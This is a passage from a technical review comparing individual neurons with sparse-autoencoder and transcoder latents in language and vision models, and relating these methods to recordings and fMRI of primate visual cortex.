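Part of the increase comes from larger models having more layers. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62, which works out to about 4,600 neurons per layer, compared with about 780 per layer in the smallest, which has 18. The limit may also be stricter for larger models, because their loss is lower and 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. Even so, 4,600 is far more than the few hundred latents that Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries used per token. Those dictionaries left part of the variance unexplained, so the two numbers come from descriptions that aren't equally accurate.

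The reply also qualifies the original 7.8%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. Counting its neurons raises the share kept to about 18%, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. The router may also make expert neurons look more selective, since each expert receives only some kinds of token. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with K-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has reported this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on which word the token is.

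Most neurons may still have one main function, a claim that inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But even if neurons are readable, a large model would not be easy to explain, because a nearly complete explanation of one token could involve hundreds of thousands of them.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

Most descriptions of neurons, like most descriptions of latents, are based on the texts that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead interpret a neuron by what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, and an automatic description of those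 texts doesn't mention the name.

An MLP neuron's input weights correspond to a receptive field, and its output vector corresponds to a dictionary atom. Receptive fields and atoms looked alike in Olshausen and Field's model, but an MLP neuron's input weights and output vector can represent quite different things. Physiologists can rarely observe what a cell adds, because its output passes through many synapses of different strengths. The nearest equivalent is to stimulate cells with light, as Shin and colleagues did.

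By this standard, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

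The "John" neuron passes this test even though its two contexts have nothing else in common, so the 1% figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input. The neuron's activity is useful for explaining why the model wrote "John", but someone monitoring the model for hacking would learn little from it, because a Bible question also activates the neuron.

Other researchers at Anthropic still describe neurons as polysemantic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from the view that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, depending on context. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a contribution. The vector a neuron adds changes only in size and sign, but later parts of the network can combine it with other neurons' outputs in different ways.

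### Neurons or latents?

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with latents by searching 13 published transcoders, the dictionaries that imitate an MLP, for latents that copy neurons. They counted a latent as a copy if its encoder weights and its atom both closely matched the same neuron. In the late layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, copies made up 37% of the dictionary but 83% of all latent activity. In the smallest model they tested, with one billion parameters, the figures were 6% and 58%. Early layers had far fewer copies.

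The copies also help explain why some latents reappear when training starts from different random weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, changing only the random start. In transcoders with about 32,000 latents, 78% of the latents that reappeared were copies of neurons. There is much stronger evidence for a latent if it matches a unit the network computes with than if it only reappears. But in the widest transcoders, which had about a million latents, the share fell to 48%. Roughly 11,500 latents reappeared without matching any single neuron, so copying explains only some of the latents that reappear.

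Latents that copy neurons clearly play a causal role in arithmetic. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing the contributions of the latents that copied those neurons cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a small set of strongly active neurons and trained a linear correction to their combined output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than when a transcoder replaced the MLP. This was true even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately, which suggests that some of what a transcoder reconstructs has little effect on the model's behaviour. Without the correction, the neurons did badly on both measures.

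Latents still have advantages over neurons. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a latent's, but its weaker ones were noticeably harder. Latents were much better at representing specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers selected the latent and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. That text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons. The neurons still detected the phrases very accurately, so a unit can detect something well without mainly representing it.

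Some concepts, such as the colour red, have no single neuron that represents them cleanly. When Gemma was asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active together. Transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons responded only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the network itself uses such combinations as units.

The better choice therefore depends partly on the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its priorities away from fully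 decomposing models into interpretable parts and towards nearer-term safety work.

### Neurons and cortical cells with two signs

A gated neuron resembles the cortical cells that one feature excites and another suppresses. Karantzas and colleagues found that both features helped predict the responses of these non-sparse cells in V4, while for sparse cells only the feature that excites them helped.

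They suggest that signalling in two directions lets the cortex represent the same number of features with fewer cells. The gated neuron in the earlier example saves a unit in this way, but it can't signal both patterns at once. Adding the inputs (3, 3) and (3, −3) gives (6, 0), which makes both u and the activation 0. The same neuron can therefore represent two features well only if they seldom occur together. A cell that is excited and suppressed at the same time could have the same problem.

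The resemblance is in form and isn't evidence of a common cause. A cell can't fire at a negative rate, so it can signal by firing less only if it keeps firing at a raised baseline. A gated neuron rests at zero and can go equally far in either direction. Karantzas and colleagues connect suppression in the cortex with inhibitory cells that target particular neurons, which wiring studies have found in mice and flies. The gated neuron's sign comes from multiplying two weighted sums, an operation engineers built in. ReLU neurons can't have negative activations, so a network that used them would have no second sign, however similar its training data were.

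## What do sparse dictionaries show when applied to vision networks and brain recordings?

Classifying photographs is similar to what a monkey's brain does when the monkey looks at them, so image classifiers can be compared with the brain more directly than language models can. Some researchers train sparse autoencoders on vision networks and look for detectors that a physiologist would recognise. Others break brain recordings into sparse components, or test whether single units in a network have counterparts in the brain.

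### Curve detectors in an image classifier

Some neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 respond to curves, as many V4 cells do. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues mapped these neurons by showing the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii, much as a physiologist would. Each neuron responded most strongly to one orientation, but they found no neuron for some orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for the missing detectors with sparse autoencoders trained on five early layers. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to curves at several of the missing orientations.

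This shows that the network's activations distinguish the missing orientations, but not that the network has separate detectors for them. Larger dictionaries tend to divide continuous quantities more finely, so new curve latents could appear even if the network represented an in-between orientation only through moderate activity in two neighbouring neurons.

Gorton also examined a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder accounted for it mainly with three latents, one for each orientation and one that responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the shared latent became weaker and the other two became stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion that the shared latent was an error, but the result depends on the penalty the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the work "a very early report". It gives examples rather than a systematic count and does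 not compare the latents with recorded cells.

InceptionV1 splits some layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton at first trained dictionaries on one branch at a time. In a later dictionary for a whole layer, many latents drew on several branches, so a dictionary for one branch would miss part of what they represent. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples that spread across layers as well.

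### Later vision networks

Dictionaries for newer networks contain detectors with no obvious counterpart in physiology. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents on a network that sorts aircraft into 70 families with 92% accuracy. One latent responded to the struts between a biplane's wings, another to windows on airliners, and a third to those on business jets. A fourth responded only on Boeing 737s, mostly to the rear landing gear and sometimes to the area around the engine. This fourth latent could be a genuine unit of the network or a combination that the sparsity penalty favoured.

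Sharma tested eight latents by setting them to zero and by blurring the parts of the image that activated them, with random latents and random image regions as controls. The results suggest that the latents carry information relevant to the classification. But Sharma picked these eight partly because they were readable, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most, so the experiment can't show how common such latents are. A random latent is also a weak control unless it is active on the same patch, since setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing.

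Karantzas and colleagues compare non-sparse V4 cells with DINO, a large vision network trained without labels. They note that DINO's activity contains "concept axes" whose two ends represent opposing meanings. Each of these cells has a similar axis, between what suppresses it and what excites it. The V4 axis belongs to one cell, whereas a DINO axis is a direction across many units.

### Sparse components of brain recordings

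Dictionary methods also work on recordings, with each cell's activity taking the place of a pixel. *The neuronal implementation of representational geometry in primate prefrontal cortex*, by Lin, Nieder and Jacob, applied sparse coding to neurons recorded while monkeys held something in memory despite interference. The components separated successive memory representations, and each component could still be traced to particular neurons. *Sparse component analysis* (Musacchio, 2026) describes a related method by Andrew Zimnik and colleagues, which aims to separate different computations within a population, whereas principal components only summarise its activity in a few dimensions.

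*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) puts a sparse autoencoder inside a transformer trained on calcium recordings from visual cortex. The autoencoder's latents describe the transformer, which is a model of the recorded cells, so an interpretable latent still has to be checked against the cells.

The most detailed comparison with artificial networks uses fMRI. In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) analysed scans of four people who each viewed 10,000 photographs. They studied three pathways beyond the early visual areas: the ventral (associated with recognising objects), the lateral (motion and social information) and the dorsal (guiding actions). For each pathway, they approximated the responses as a sum of 20 components. They required the components' responses and their weights in each voxel (a small cube of brain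 tissue) to be non-negative, and gave both exponential priors. For non-negative numbers, such a prior has the same effect as the absolute-value penalty in sparse coding. However, their method uses only 20 components for thousands of voxels, whereas an overcomplete dictionary would have more components than voxels.

The team kept components that were consistent across people and compared them with ratings of what the photographs showed. In the ventral pathway, the components' responses correlated with ratings for faces (0.80), bodies (0.70), scenes (0.63), food (0.60) and text (0.44). The lateral pathway had components for implied motion (0.66), group interactions (0.45) and hand actions (0.45). The dorsal components were harder to interpret.

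Marvi and colleagues then extracted components from image classifiers in the same way. For each pair of photographs, they counted how often, over 50 runs, the same component responded most strongly to both. Correlating the brain's counts with the network's gave a score for shared components. The table compares this with two standard measures, using the classifier AlexNet:

| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
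|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting voxels from the network's units | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| The same, with an untrained network | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Comparing distances between images | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Shared components | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

A network trained to label objects predicts all three pathways about equally well by the first measure. By the last measure, it resembles mainly the ventral pathway, and its scores for the other two are close to those of an untrained network. The last result fits better with what the pathways do, but the difference depends on how the components are compared. The similarity was modest in all three pathways when Marvi and colleagues paired the same components one to one.

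### Do brains and networks share axes?

The distance measure in the table, representational similarity analysis, ignores how individual units respond. Suppose one cell responds only to faces and another only to food, so a face gives the activity (1, 0) and food gives (0, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns these into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each unit now responds to both images, but the distance between the two patterns is still 1.41, so the measure gives the same score to cells that each respond to one category and cells that respond to a mixture.

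Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, used measures that do depend on the axes. They found that axes were consistent between individuals, between networks of different designs, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense, such as vision. As a control, they rotated one system's axes at random. This made the match worse, which suggests that the original axes are not arbitrary. The original axes also kept the number of active neurons low, as expected of a sparse code.

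However, axes that recur across systems are not necessarily interpretable. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) treats recurrence and agreement with an interpretable feature as separate ways an axis can be special. It finds that language models' own axes carry information that random rotations lose, but still match worse than the best possible rotation.

Zhou and Klindt tested whether more readable neurons also have closer matches in other networks. They proved that under idealised conditions, each neuron in an optimal network encodes exactly one underlying variable. The conditions include sparse, non-negative variables, neural activity that can't be negative, a limit on energy, and exactly as many neurons as variables. If two systems come close to this, readable neurons in one should have close matches in the other. In all 12 ordered pairs of four vision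 networks, neurons that scored higher on an automatic measure of readability tended to have better matches.

The evidence from animals is much weaker. Zhou and Klindt used the responses of 58 neurons in one macaque and 110 in another to 3,200 images. All the neurons were in inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late visual area important for recognising objects. The correlation between readability and best match was 0.16 in one direction (p = 0.10) and 0.14 in the other (p = 0.31). Neither correlation is statistically significant, and even if both were real, readability would explain less than 3% of the variation in how well neurons match.

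Shared axes could have causes other than a shared sparse code. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that solving a hard enough task can by itself force different systems to use the same axes. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* considers whether nonlinear activation functions make some axes better than others for performing a task. Biological importance can't be the whole explanation, because networks contain units selective for particular classes even though faces and food have no biological importance to them.

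### Can superposition hide a match?

If two systems mix the same features differently, their neurons could look unrelated. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives an example in which each neuron combines two features equally. One network pairs feature 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, while the other pairs 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on. If the features are uncorrelated, each neuron's correlation with its best match in the other network is only 0.5, even though both networks represent the same features.

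Comparing distances between images doesn't avoid the problem. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives the expected score for two networks that compress their features at random and independently. If both compress the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons, the score is about 0.09. Two networks with 500 neurons each would score higher, about 0.17, even if they shared only half of their 1,000 features, because they compress them less.

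Longon and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders can uncover such hidden matches. They trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starts, then matched the units of each pair. In a deep layer of ResNet50, a standard classifier, latents matched better than neurons, but in a middle layer they matched worse. In a vision transformer, latents matched better in both layers tested.

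They also used latents to predict activity in the high-level ventral cortex of four people from the fMRI dataset that Marvi and colleagues used. The autoencoders had never received brain data. For the person reported in the main text, replacing neurons with latents improved predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer, and the other three people showed similar patterns.

This gain fits the superposition hypothesis but doesn't confirm it. Latents are calculated from the neurons' activations, so they can't contain new information, but the nonlinear encoder can make existing information easier for a linear prediction to use. It could do this by recovering features from superposition or, as Longon and colleagues acknowledge, by building useful new combinations. Their control, an autoencoder with random weights, accounts for the number of units and their sparseness but not for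 what a trained encoder might construct. Predicting one network's latents from the other's also usually worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons, which they attribute partly to errors in both autoencoders.

Liu and colleagues found that latents also improved predictions between DINO and CLIP, another large vision network, in most comparisons. But they trained the two autoencoders together, partly to rebuild each network's activations from the other's latents, so training directly rewarded what the test measured. They leave open whether the result extends to brain recordings. They also point out that some tuning, such as that of V1 complex cells and face cells, is strikingly similar across individuals and species, which is hard to reconcile with features being mixed arbitrarily in each brain.

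### Matches without a shared code

Two systems can appear to match because of the images used to compare them. If most photographs of food in a collection have warm colours, a cell that responds to warm colours will correlate with a latent that responds to food. Testing on more photographs of the same kind would not reveal the difference, but a picture of a blue cake might. Similar training images can also produce a match, since many learning procedures find the same filters in photographs. Such a match may reflect the structure of the images more than any similarity in how the two systems compute.

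Using the same sparse method on both systems creates another problem, because the sparsity penalty could produce similar units in both dictionaries even if neither system contains them. Comparisons with untrained networks help detect matches that come from the method alone. Marvi and colleagues found that the trained network scored higher than the untrained one for the ventral pathway, so the method alone is unlikely to have produced that match.

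Brain signals that average over many cells add to the uncertainty. Suppose a voxel contained 100 cells, each responding independently to 1% of images. About 63% of images would activate at least one cell, so a very sparse code could look dense. A real fMRI voxel contains far more cells. A component for faces could come from cells that each respond to most faces, or from neighbouring cells that each respond to a different part of a face. The component shows that face-related activity is concentrated in certain places, but not what any one cell represents.

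Electrodes reduce this problem but don't always remove it. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) analyses recordings from two monkeys, where each measurement averages the activity of the neurons near one electrode. About 1,000 electrodes per animal cover V1, V4 and IT well, but a match to one electrode isn't necessarily a match to one neuron.

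### Predicting cells and controlling them

A model can predict a neuron's responses to photographs while relying on the wrong features. In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues tested models that predicted the responses of visual neurons about equally well. They used each model to create images meant to drive a neuron at 11 different firing rates, some far outside its usual range, and showed them to monkeys while recording the neuron's responses.

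*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares two versions of ResNet-50, one trained to resist tiny image changes designed to fool it. Both predicted neurons' responses to natural images almost equally well. But when monkeys saw the synthesised images the next day, only those made with the robust version controlled the neurons' responses precisely.

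According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, models that failed tended to add very fine detail, which had less effect on the neurons. Some of them could nevertheless predict which images made by *other* models would work. The theory explains this with linear regression, and a small example shows how it can happen. Suppose each image has an amount of coarse detail, c, and fine detail, f. In natural images, c has a standard deviation of 1 and f, which varies independently, only 0.02. The cell's response is simply c. Each model raises its prediction by 2.6 with the smallest possible change to the image:

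| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted response | c | c + 5f |
| Variance explained in natural images | 100% | 99% |
| Change in c | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Change in f | 0 | 0.5 |
| Actual change in the cell's response | 2.6 | 0.1 |

Increases in model B's prediction come mostly from fine detail, but the cell does not respond to fine detail. Natural images barely reveal this error because a change of 0.5 in f is 25 times its usual variation. Model B still correctly predicts the effect of model A's image, which changes only c.

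The same problem could affect the evidence from sparse autoencoders. Longon and colleagues' latents improved predictions of brain responses to natural photographs, but this doesn't establish that the brain responds to the same features as the latents. A stronger test would be to create one set of images using predictions based on latents and another using predictions based on neurons, then measure which set changes the brain's responses by the intended amount.
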